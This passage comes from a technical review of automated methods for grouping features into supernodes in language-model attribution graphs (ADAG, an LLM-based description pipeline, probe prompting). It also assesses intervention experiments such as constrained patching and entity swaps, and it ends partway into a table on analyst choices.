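ADAG clearly improves on standard clustering of the joined lists, but its advantage over the plain mean is small. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing inputs and outputs separately on each prompt. The silhouette score of 0.19 is also low, and it fell to 0.07 with 16 clusters. Many neurons are therefore almost as close to another cluster as to their own, and a slightly different method could move them. The measure of opposite pairs is lenient, because it ignores pairs that agree on one candidate token and disagree on the other four.

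### ADAG's descriptions and clusters

For each cluster, ADAG averages the members' profiles and has language models write two descriptions, one of the inputs and one of the outputs. It scores each description by how well another model can predict the profile from it, as in the explainer-simulator method. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a label of a few words.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of an expert annotator who saw the same evidence. They used eight supernodes that people had selected by hand in the Dallas circuit. On inputs, the human descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the machine descriptions 0.774, and each scored higher on four supernodes. On outputs, the machine descriptions scored 0.812 and the human descriptions 0.648, and the human descriptions did not score higher on any supernode.

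The output result overstates the machine's advantage, because ADAG generated 20 descriptions for each supernode and kept the one that did best on the same score used in the comparison. The annotator apparently had no chance to select descriptions this way. With only one annotator and eight supernodes from one circuit, the results suggest that machine descriptions are good enough to use, but not that they are generally better.

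In the full test on the capitals questions, ADAG also had to find the groups. The researchers then zeroed the activations of one cluster at a time. These are some of the results for the Dallas question.

| Cluster switched off | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
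| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |

The higher probability for "Austin" fits the label "not[southern capitals]", which marks a cluster that suppresses those answers. The other two results also fit their labels. Without the neurons that promote capitals, Llama names the state, and without those for Dallas, it no longer identifies which state the question is about. On a question with the answer "Atlanta", Llama tended to answer "Georgia", but when the researchers switched off a cluster labeled "state name bias", "Atlanta" became the most likely answer. Switching off most other clusters had little effect.

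However, ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster appears to combine "Dallas" and "Texas", which are separate supernodes in the hand-made version of this circuit. This is a drawback because the arrow between them is the first of the two reasoning steps. ADAG seems to have done the same elsewhere, since its labels include "Los Angeles California", "Oklahoma Tulsa" and "Georgia Savannah". The method makes this likely because a profile records where an effect starts and ends but not the steps between. A Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron both trace back to the token "Dallas" and both support "Austin", so their profiles can be nearly the same even though one neuron activates the other.

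More clusters might separate the two steps. With 64, the diagram shows that Llama uses information about Dallas and Texas to answer, but it no longer shows that Llama gets from the city to the state. The Dallas prompt was interesting because it raised the question of whether Llama takes that step.

The labels also need to be read with care. The appendices of the ADAG paper contain two lists of labels for what appear to be the same 64 clusters, and the lists often disagree. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other, and cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Some of the longer descriptions that the labels summarise are partly nonsense. The input description for the Dallas and Texas cluster gives "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples alongside "Dallas". The summarising model turned this into a sensible label,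 but a reader who sees only the label can't tell how poor the description was.

A label can also be too narrow. When Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger model, one cluster was labeled "Sacramento S-capitals". Switching it off reduced the probability of "Austin" to 1.0 per cent, although Austin does not begin with S. The researchers more plausibly describe the cluster in their text as a broad supernode for capitals.

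In a test on a larger set of prompts, ADAG traced all 10,000 sums of the kind used in the earlier study of Haiku and grouped the neurons into 256 clusters. The tracing took about six hours on four GPUs. For 18 + 24, the graph includes a cluster labeled "sums near 42", which is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another that is active when the sum is even. Such clusters match earlier evidence that Llama adds numbers by combining many rough rules. But neither switching off nor doubling any single cluster changed the model's answer. This would be expected if many rules overlap, but it leaves the importance of each cluster uncertain.

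Arora and colleagues also found clusters that made Llama more or less likely to give unsafe medical advice when they changed the clusters' activity.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues' pipeline needs no gradients or clustering algorithm once it has a pruned graph. They ran it mainly on Gemma-2-2B with single-layer transcoders and used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every step. For each feature, GPT-5 mini reads five passages that activate the feature, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. GPT-5 mini then groups the descriptions in three phases.

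In the first phase, GPT-5 mini receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named supernodes for them. Its input also includes the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, so it can identify which distinctions matter. In the second phase, it assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly to existing supernodes. In the third, it merges equivalent supernodes, drops irrelevant ones and moves clearly misplaced features. It can leave a feature ungrouped in any phase.

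The process costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

The instructions to GPT-5 mini run to several pages and settle many questions that an analyst would otherwise decide case by case. They require separate groups for features that represent a concept ("Texas"), features that promote it ("say Texas") and features that suppress it. They limit names to five words and favour proper nouns over general categories. If a word in the prompt has several meanings, GPT-5 mini should put features for the irrelevant meanings in a fallback group.

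This last rule shows the difference between a feature's meaning and its role. One feature in the Dallas graph is described as "capital (economics)" because the passages that activate it are about finance. A human analyst might find that it receives input from the word "capital" and helps produce the name of a city, and so put it in the "capital" supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan graph by its role in the same way. GPT-5 mini has no access to those connections, so the rule keeps the feature out of that supernode.

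Under another rule, GPT-5 mini must leave grammatical features ungrouped. The general instructions make an exception for prompts about grammar, but the instructions for the first phase forbid such groups "under any circumstances". The rule keeps groups for "of" and "is" out of the Dallas diagram. But on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", which Gemma continues with "are", the singular and plural features may well be the mechanism an analyst wants to find.

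### Are the groups as good as a person's?

Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with those in 15 graphs that the *circuit-tracer* team had annotated by hand. For every supernode, human or automatic, a language model described each feature and combined the descriptions into one for the group. A judge model then took two tests. In feature detection, it was given the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one that belonged to the group. In text detection, it was given ten passages and had to pick the five that activated features in the group. The wrong options came from features in the same graph that were not in any group.

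| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 11.6 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | n/a |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | n/a |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic supernodes are at least as interpretable as the human ones. The pattern was similar with judges from Google and Anthropic, although with Anthropic's the human supernodes scored slightly higher on text detection (72.0 per cent against 70.9).

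The pipeline's lead in feature detection is weak evidence that its groups are better. The pipeline groups features with similar descriptions, and the test measures whether a feature's description resembles a summary of the group's descriptions. People had other evidence, including the graph's edges, and sometimes had good reason to combine features with different descriptions. The "Michael Jordan" supernode would probably do badly on this test because it includes features like "synergy", even though they belong there.

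The wrong options also favour the full pipeline. The human annotators grouped about 34 features per graph and left out hundreds, perhaps often because the diagram needed only a few examples of each kind. If an annotator put three Texas features in a supernode and left out a fourth, the fourth could appear as a wrong option that fits the description perfectly. The full pipeline considers every feature, so the ones it leaves out are more likely to be unrelated to its groups. Consistent with this, feature detection stays between 80 and 84 per cent whether the pipeline groups the top 50 features or the top 200, and reaches 93.4 per cent only when it considers them all.

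The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between the human groups and the pipeline's groups from the top 50 features, which are similar in size. Their text detection scores are nearly identical. This supports the limited claim that someone who reads a group's description can recognise the text that activates its members about as well for automatic groups as for human ones.

Neither test measures whether the members of a group play the same role in the graph. GPT-5 mini could not have taken this into account when forming the groups, because it had no information about the features' layers, their token positions or the edges between them. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that human analysts often work backwards from the output. The tests also can't detect omissions, because if the pipeline left out a whole step of the mechanism, its other supernodes would score just as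 well.

Patel and colleagues' own experiment on arithmetic is the best evidence for the gap. They ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting supernodes. About 65 per cent of the names referred to tokens in the problem, such as "plus sign", and 29 per cent referred to the output of a number. Only 12, less than 1 per cent, referred to any mechanism of addition. Yet the supernodes from 20 of these graphs scored 87 per cent for feature detection and 70 per cent for text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

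The descriptions are probably part of the problem. Text passages misled even the researchers who labeled Haiku's addition features, and GPT-5 mini is given only five passages per feature. Grouping can't recover details that the descriptions omit. ADAG found clusters for particular sums in Llama because it compared neurons over the whole range of addition problems. But the two results come from different models and units, so they don't fully isolate the effect of the method.

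### Recovering the missing state

The capitals questions suit the pipeline better, because the intermediate step is a concept that appears in ordinary text. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts in the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline formed a supernode for the correct state or country for 97 of them. Two of the other three graphs contained suitable features that the pipeline had not grouped, and the third had none left after pruning.

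The researchers counted a success when the supernode's name matched the state or country, and they corrected accidental matches by hand. A matching name doesn't show that the supernode lies between the city and the capital, so they also tested this on the model. Suppressing the supernode's features lowered the probability of the right capital, and amplifying them raised it, including on prompts that Gemma had initially got wrong.

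GPT-5 mini might also produce the expected answer from its training. Its input includes the prompt, its training covered which state contains Birmingham, and it may have been trained on text about the Dallas circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using a system that explains the parts of known circuits. The system seemed competitive with human experts on six tasks from the literature, but the researchers warn that a language model can reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. They add that the expert explanations may be subjective or incomplete. They suggest testing instead whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another in the model. This test doesn't need a human explanation for comparison, and it might suit supernodes well.

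Patel and colleagues instruct GPT-5 mini to take names only from the feature descriptions, and one result suggests that it does. They repeated the capitals experiment using Gemma's MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. On the prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode but the neuron graph did not. GPT-5 mini received the same prompt both times, so if it had used outside knowledge to name the groups, it would probably have produced "Vermont" in both.

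The neuron experiment also shows how much the pipeline depends on units that are easy to describe. The pipeline placed 60.2 per cent of the transcoder features in supernodes but only 21.6 per cent of the neurons. ADAG depends less on clear concepts because it groups neurons before they are described.

Using unpublished circuits is another way to avoid memorised answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short programs, so each component's job was known. Its agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. HYVE explains attention heads and MLP layers one at a time and does not form supernodes, but it does the testing that both grouping systems leave to the researcher.

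With the best language model for each measure, HYVE chose the right type of role for 79 per cent of components and correctly described the overall task of 83 per cent of the transformers. The proposals usually followed from the observations, but the testing was more often flawed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without an error, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which designed weaker experiments.

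Good results on these small transformers did not always carry over to an ordinary model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but when Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on a ten-component addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, Gemini got seven components wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. There is no comparable benchmark for supernodes yet.

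### What counts as similar

The two grouping systems disagree about which features belong together because they use different evidence, as the table shows.

| | ADAG | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of similarity | Which prompt tokens activate the neurons and which answers they affect | Passages that activate the features and tokens they promote, as described in words |
| Basis for a group | A whole set of related prompts | One prompt |
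| Number of groups | Set by the researcher | Left to GPT-5 mini, within its instructions |
| Information not used | Layers, and edges between neurons | Layers, positions and edges |
| Typical mistake | Merging successive steps, such as Dallas and Texas | Separating features with different meanings but the same role |

Grouping over a set of prompts makes diagrams easier to compare. An ADAG cluster contains the same neurons on every prompt, so the same box in two diagrams represents the same group. The drawback is that ADAG's Dallas graph contains many weak clusters about other places, such as Hawaii and Iowa, which a person would have left out.

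*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) proposes clustering units by the edges between them in the attribution graph, which neither system does. It also uses spectral clustering, and repeats the process to produce coarser and coarser versions of the graph. Strongly connected nodes end up in the same supernode. This would suit a chain such as the Copenhagen features. It suits the acronym graph less well, because the three "digital" features connect to the "say D_" features but not to one another, so the method would tend to merge a cause with its effect.

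*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) clusters prompts instead of nodes. It traces a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks for each prompt, groups prompts whose circuits share components into families, and gives each family one representative circuit. This could reduce the number of graphs a person has to read, but not the number of nodes in each graph.

Automation moves many of the analyst's decisions to the designer. In ADAG, the designer chooses the set of prompts, the pruning threshold, how to combine the similarities and how many clusters to form. In the pipeline by Patel and colleagues, the designer writes the rules about grammar, alternate meanings and names. These decisions are explicit and apply equally to every graph, so an analyst can't adjust them to favour a preferred explanation of one prompt. But the designer's decisions can still affect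 the result as much as an analyst's choices do. Varying them would show which supernodes remain, and the tests of ADAG with 16 and 64 clusters are a small step in that direction.

### Searching a thousand graphs

Cheap annotation lets researchers look for interesting mechanisms without deciding in advance where to look. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them with the preceding sentence for context. They kept only cases where Gemma's most likely next word was correct, had a probability of at most 0.8, and was not a word like "the". Their pipeline annotated all 1,000 graphs. At three to six cents each, this would have cost roughly $30 to $60. By the usual estimate, human annotation would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

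GPT-5.4 then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs for manual review and presented two as interesting.

One graph is for the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph has several supernodes about rivers, although the text does not mention water. When Gemma kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so Patel and colleagues suggest that the river features reflect planning. A simpler explanation may be that Gemma needs these features just to predict "Fork", because "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. Suppressing the river features and checking whether "Fork" changes or only the later words do would help separate the two explanations.

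The other graph is for a sentence about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continues with "Animated". It contains supernodes for several award categories, and Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma evaluates the possible answers in parallel. But they used *circuit-tracer*'s default settings, which trace back from up to ten likely next tokens. A graph that starts from "Animated", "Documentary" and other categories will contain features that promote each one. Many uncertain predictions might produce a similar graph.

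Searching on this scale also tends to select mistakes, because a wrongly labeled supernode can make an ordinary graph look surprising and raise its rating for an unexpected mechanism. The search may also miss real surprises, because GPT-5.4's instructions illustrate the qualities with published findings such as the hidden "Texas" step, which could steer it towards similar findings. Nobody has reported how many of the 990 graphs that the researchers did not review were interesting, but reading a random sample would give an estimate.

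## What does an intervention on a supernode show?

A supernode can have a sensible name without playing the role that the name implies. To check, researchers change the activity of its features while the original model runs and see how this affects the other supernodes and the output. The results may contradict the name, but even if they fit it, the reason may have little to do with what the name describes.

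### Constrained patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, so changing its contribution at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. For example, if a feature in layer 1 contributes to layers 2 and 3, reducing its contribution to layer 2 may already lower the output of layer 3. The intervention would then reduce the layer 3 contribution as well.

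Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations. They then choose a multiplier M and a range of layers. For every feature in the supernode, they change the recorded MLP output of each layer in the range by

(M − 1) × a × d,

where a is the feature's normal activation and d is the vector it contributes to that layer per unit of activation. An M of 0 removes the feature's contribution, and an M of −1 reverses it. Finally, they hold the MLP outputs in the range at their new values and let the model compute the later layers, with attention still fixed at the recorded patterns.

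The knock-on effects of an intervention can develop freely only after the patched range. If an analyst patches a layer 1 feature over layers 1 to 5, features in layer 3 receive different input, but they cannot pass the difference on to the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, which the procedure holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also describe an iterative version that recomputes the features inside the range. It captures more of the consequences, but errors can cascade because it repeatedly translates between features and the model's internal state.

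Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the output. If the experiment holds attention fixed, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the edge from A to B describes the same linear connection that the experiment uses. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether C and the output also change.

To test such connections more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its measured effect on the model. In a separate comparison, the local replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well for a few layers and much worse in later layers.

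### Two wrong answers to 36 + 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95 by combining one path for the approximate size of the sum with another for its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one supernode at a time to test whether the paths were separate.

Reversing the feature for numbers ending in 6 weakened the "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" features, while the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. The effect on "_6 + _9" was almost guaranteed, but the effects on the later features were not. Reversing the features for numbers near 30 or near 59 weakened the path for size and left the path for the last digit unchanged. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a single large effect, because both paths should have weakened each time if the interventions had merely damaged Haiku's ability to add.

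The answers are harder to explain. Haiku confidently answered 98 with "_6" suppressed, and it answered 91 with "_9" suppressed. One possible explanation fits the first answer but not the second. The model may have kept the 9 of 59, added it to itself to get a number ending in 8, and taken the tens digit from the path for size. With "_9" suppressed, the same process would add 6 + 6 and produce 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology.

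In both answers the last digit changed and the tens digit did not, which supports the claim that the last digit has its own path. The answers don't show how the model arrived at the wrong digit. If the team had tried only the first intervention, the neat explanation would have seemed confirmed.

### The analyst's choices

The experimenter has to choose the multiplier, because the graph does not determine it. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues often use negative multiples of the normal activation. When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set it far above its typical level. They describe these choices as somewhat ad hoc, and suspect they need such strong interventions because their experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely.

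The choice of multiplier can affect whether a supernode seems to matter to an analyst. On the acronym prompt, a multiplier of −1 on "say _A" hardly changed the probability of "DAG", but a multiplier of −5 changed it noticeably. This supernode has only one feature and acts mainly through "say DA_".

The effect also depends on which layers are patched. The "Analytics" features on the same prompt act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Extending the patch to later layers at first increases the effect on the output, because the patch covers more of what the "Analytics" features contribute. Once the patch reaches the features they act through, it holds those features' contributions at their normal values, and the effect shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues chose the end of the range that suppressed the output most. This is reasonable, since any single range would suit some supernodes badly,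 but it means the published effects are the largest they found.

The researchers usually changed whole supernodes and checked only the direction of the effects, which they call a very coarse form of validation. In principle, a graph predicts how much every feature would change if any other feature were changed at any layer. A prediction that a group of features will become less active is much easier to satisfy, especially when the analyst can adjust the strength and layers of the intervention.

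### Why an effect does not confirm a label

Even a large effect in the predicted direction shows only that the features affect the output. If suppressing a "Texas" supernode removes the answer "Austin", its features must contribute to that answer, but the answer would also disappear if they represented US states in general, cities in Texas or the word "Austin" itself. The mistaken label "sum = _5" would also have passed this kind of test.

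Testing a label requires a prediction that does not also follow from rival labels. Substitution tests a label better than suppression does because the label has to imply which new answer will appear. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento", a result that general "US state" features could not explain. By contrast, suppressing ADAG's clusters mostly tested whether they affected the output.

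Birardi and Paulo use substitution to test labels on a large scale. They also propose their own way of forming supernodes, called probe prompting.

### Labeling features with new prompts

Probe prompting labels a feature by how it responds to a few new prompts closely related to the original. The label therefore describes what the feature does in that particular setting rather than across text in general. This method could suit features like the "synergy" one in the Michael Jordan graph.

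The June 2026 revision of the paper applies the method to Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder. From each graph, the program keeps the most influential features, up to a cumulative 95 per cent of the total influence. A language model then picks the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them, with wording and structure close to the original. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

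The program measures each feature's activation on every token of the probes and condenses the results into a few numbers, called a Cross-Prompt Activation Signature. The signature separates content words from 87 function words, such as "is", "the" and "of". One of its numbers is

100 × (f − s) ÷ m,

where f is the feature's highest activation on a function word, s is its highest on a content word, and m is the larger of the two. A feature that reaches 60 on "is" but only 15 on any content word scores 75.

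Another number, sparsity, is the peak activation minus the average, divided by the peak. One feature in a Delaware graph is active on all nine tokens of the probe "A major city in Delaware, USA is Wilmington", with a peak of 41.3 and an average of 31.4, so its sparsity is 0.24. A feature active on only one of the nine tokens would score 0.89. The program uses the median sparsity across the probes on which the feature is active.

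It then assigns one of four roles by going through the following rules in order and stopping at the first match.

| Role | Rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Same peak token in at least 80% of probes, and no other peak token | Texas |
| Say X | Function-word score of at least 50, confidence of at least 0.90 that the peaks are on function words, and layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
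| Relationship | Sparsity below 0.45 | (capital) related |
| Concept | Layer 3 or earlier, or confidence of at least 0.50 that the peaks are on content words, or function-word score below 50 | Hopper |

The program discards features that match no rule. It names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they are most active. It names a "Say X" feature after the nearest content word within seven tokens of the function word where the feature peaks, searching forward from "is" or "the" and backward from "of". It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, leaving out those whose role or name varies too much between probes.

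The rules are easy to audit because an analyst can trace each name to specific activations and thresholds, but they can still fail in predictable ways. For example, a "Say X" feature that peaked on "is" in every probe would match the first rule as written, and the program would treat it as a detector for "is". The probes therefore need to put different function words before the word that the feature promotes.

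Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot graphs, then fixed them before the main experiments. They say in their limitations section that they did not formally test how sensitive the results are to these values. But they report in an appendix that moving each of four main thresholds by 10 per cent changed the roles of at most 1.5 per cent of features. This suggests the roles are fairly stable, though the check did not cover whether the names or the interventions would change. In the same appendix, they clustered the signatures without the rules and found that the best number of groups was between 8 and 13, so the four roles are a simplification.

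### A feature that peaks on "is"

The method gives a meaning to node 20-clt-hp:74108 in the Dallas graph. On the original prompt, this feature is active only on the final "is". It could detect the word "is" or help produce whatever comes next. The probes help distinguish between these possibilities.

| Prompt | Where the feature is active |
|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | "is" (3.6) |
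| The capital city of Texas is Austin | "is" (26.3) |
| The primary city serving as the seat of government … is the capital city | "as" (17.0), first "the" (20.9), "is" (29.9), second "the" (62.9) |
| Three other probes | No visible activity |

The other three probes also contain "is", so the feature is not simply detecting that word. Its peak token differs between probes, which rules out the dictionary role. All its visible activity is on function words, and it is in layer 20, so it meets the conditions for "Say X". Its strongest activation is on "the" just before "capital", so it is named "Say (capital)".

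This name is much more informative than "is", but it is still ambiguous. The feature might promote the word "capital" or the name of a capital. In the second row of the table, the next word is "Austin", so the naming rule would have produced "Say (Austin)" there. A probe that leads to a capital outside Texas would help to distinguish these readings.

### Swapping one entity for another

To test the names, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma answer a question about one entity as if it were about another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, Gemma normally answers "Indianapolis". In one swap, they multiplied the features for Indiana and its capital by −2 and those for Minnesota and its capital by 20. Gemma then predicted "St", the beginning of "St. Paul".

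They ran such swaps in four domains, where the model had to give the capital of the state containing a city, the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company behind a product, or the first name of a painting's artist. All four need an intermediate step, such as identifying the state or the book. For each pair of entities, they tried seven combinations of features: those for the input, the intermediate step or the answer alone, any two of these, and all three. If a swap failed, they searched for a better strength between 0.1 and 20.

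The procedure differs from constrained patching in two ways. It lets attention change, so fewer of the effects follow automatically from the graph's construction. It also appears to add each feature's vectors at successive layers, which Ameisen and colleagues avoided because of double-counting. The search over strengths may partly compensate for the double-counting, but it makes a particular strength hard to interpret.

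The experiment had two control conditions. Matched random sets had as many features in each layer as the labeled sets, but none from the supernodes for the domain's concepts. Influence-matched sets contained the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their names, up to the same total influence as the labeled features. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer.

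| Domain | Pairs | Labeled supernodes | Matched random | Influence-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labeled supernodes did better in every domain, by a very large margin for capitals and books. The advantage for paintings is less certain. The influence-matched test covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. The labeled features succeeded on 16.1 per cent of those, and their advantage there could easily be due to chance. For products, the published counts imply that this test covered 90 pairs rather than 132. The labeled features succeeded on half of those pairs.

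The random result for US capitals also seems too low. It is supposed to be the best result from three random sets, with a search over strengths, so it should be at least the 4.6 per cent average that the paper reports elsewhere for single random sets at the default strength. Even if no two sets had succeeded on the same pair, the best-of-three rate at that strength would have been only about 14 per cent, so the labeled features would still have a large lead.

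The definition of success was generous. A swap counted as a success if Gemma's continuation included the full answer or any substantial word from it, or if its first token was part of the answer. In one success for paintings, "Claude" became slightly more likely, but the original artist's name, "Georges", still dominated. The controls were judged by the same definition, so its generosity does not explain the gap between the controls and the labeled features.

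### How much tuning contributes

The headline rates come from choosing the best combination of features and the best strength for each pair after seeing the results. The next table shows how much these choices affect the percentage of swaps that succeed.

| Domain | All features, strength 20 | Best single combination for the domain | Best combination for each pair | Best combination and strength for each pair |
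|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 31.4 | 43.6 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| Books | 6.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Products | 23.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Paintings | 4.4 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 18.9 |

To predict a swap, one would have to fix the combination beforehand. The second column is therefore a better guide to the labels' predictive value than the last column, although it still reflects a choice made after the fact. For US capitals, choosing the combination separately for each pair raises the rate from 43.6 to 69.8 per cent with the same labels.

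The controls allowed less choice than the labeled condition. For each pair, there were seven combinations to choose from in the labeled condition, three sets in the random condition and one in the influence-matched condition. All three conditions used the same search over strengths. Neither control matches the labeled sets in both number of features and influence. At the same total influence, the labeled sets contain many more features than the influence-matched ones.

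Using every relevant supernode usually made the swap less successful. For books, swapping the book and author features together succeeded on 66.7 per cent of pairs, but adding the character features reduced this to 5.6 per cent. Birardi and Paulo suggest that features for the input represent what the model reads, while the others represent what it should produce. The character features may have accurate labels and still interfere with the swap, so a failed swap does not prove that a label is wrong.

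An intervention can also fail because it is too strong. At strength 20, many swaps involving Oklahoma made Gemma begin its output with a fragment of computer code, but 37 of 42 such swaps worked at strength 5.

Intervening on different combinations of features also tests different claims. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" features makes "Austin" more likely almost directly, so it reveals little about how Gemma computes the capital. Swapping only the features for the intermediate step is more informative, because the model must still compute Austin from Texas. At the default strength, these swaps succeeded on 24.1 per cent of pairs for capitals, 63.3 per cent for books, 9.1 per cent for products and 1.1 per cent for paintings. The evidence that the labels identify a usable intermediate step is therefore strong for books and weak for paintings.

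### Human and automatic groups for Dallas

Birardi and Paulo compared the automatic supernodes with the public human annotation of the Dallas graph. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about each of the other 49 states. To do this, they amplified the Dallas, Texas and Austin features from either the automatic grouping or the human one, with the same choice of combinations and strengths for each.

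The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. A control that shuffled the human labels among the same features, which the main text calls the random control, succeeded for none. This control used the same seven combinations and the same search over strengths as the human condition, and it amplified nearly as many features per run (3.4 on average, compared with 4.0). The success of the human groups therefore depended on which features the labels selected, not just on having several attempts.

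A difference of two states does not show that the automatic groups are better. All the human groups belong to one graph, which served as the target in every swap, so the 49 results are not independent tests of human labeling. The features to suppress came from the automatic pipeline even in the human condition, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing which features to amplify for one target graph.

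The automatic condition amplified an average of 96.5 features per run and got about the same result as amplifying four features chosen by a person. Most of those 96.5 may be unnecessary, and some could be mislabeled without causing the swap to fail. A successful swap is therefore much stronger evidence for the group as a whole than for each member's label.

An influence-only control, which amplified the most influential Dallas features as a single set, succeeded for at most 6 of the 49 states. In an earlier version, the control could use the automatic labels to select different subsets, and its best result was 82 per cent. Birardi and Paulo reasonably rejected that version because the control was meant to work without labels. But the new version removed the choice of subsets as well as the labels. Giving the control seven arbitrary subsets of the same features would show how much the labels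 and the choice of subsets each contributed.

### Removing an answer and producing another

If the test had been how often the original answer disappeared, the random sets would have outperformed the labeled features in three of the four domains. At the default strength, the random sets removed the original answer in 74 to 88 per cent of runs, depending on the domain. The labeled features removed it more often only for US capitals, at 92.8 per cent compared with 83.4. For paintings, they removed it in 37.8 per cent of runs, compared with 74.4 for the random sets.

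Birardi and Paulo explain that any large enough disruption can remove an answer, but producing a particular new one requires features that carry specific information. This is a strong reason to be cautious about experiments that only suppress a supernode. Birardi and Paulo's interventions are much stronger than switching off a few features, so random sets of features might do less damage in an ordinary suppression experiment. An analyst can check this by suppressing a random set of the same size as the supernode on the same prompt.

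Failed swaps can show what is wrong with a label. In a swap meant to redirect a question from Vermont to Kansas, Gemma named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" features seem to represent cities in Kansas more than the state's link to its capital. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, amplifying the features labeled as the company made Gemma predict "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. Those features strongly affected the output, but they did not represent what their label implied.

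Successful swaps can hide similar problems. The graphs for Dallas and for Oakland, California, share 15 features that the program labels "Say (Austin)" in the first graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. It labels another four "Texas" in the first and "California" in the second. Birardi and Paulo treat these changes as appropriate because the features' roles change with the prompt. But a feature that promotes Austin on one prompt and Sacramento on another is probably a general "say a capital" feature, and other features must determine which capital the model names.

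For books, 39.7 per cent of the features that appeared in the graphs for two different characters had names that seemed unrelated to each other, compared with 7.3 per cent for US capitals. The researchers think their keyword matching may handle literary names badly, so the true figure could be lower. Yet books had the highest rate of successful swaps, which suggests that a swap can work even when many labels are unreliable.

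Part of the problem is that the probes for one graph mention few alternatives. The Dallas probes name only one state, so a feature that responds to every US state would peak on "Texas" and be labeled "Texas". Birardi and Paulo propose adding near-miss probes, which differ from the original in one detail that the model might confuse. A sentence about Oakland would show whether a "Texas" feature also responds to California, and one about Houston would show whether it responds to Texas or only to Dallas.

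## How much of a claimed circuit comes from the analyst?

By the time an intervention tests a diagram, the analyst and the tool designers have already decided what to trace, what to keep and what to call it. Many of these decisions could reasonably have been different. The table lists the decisions roughly in the order they arise.

| Choice | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
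| Prompt | A couplet, a capital city, a sum | Rough share of prompts that gave satisfying insight |
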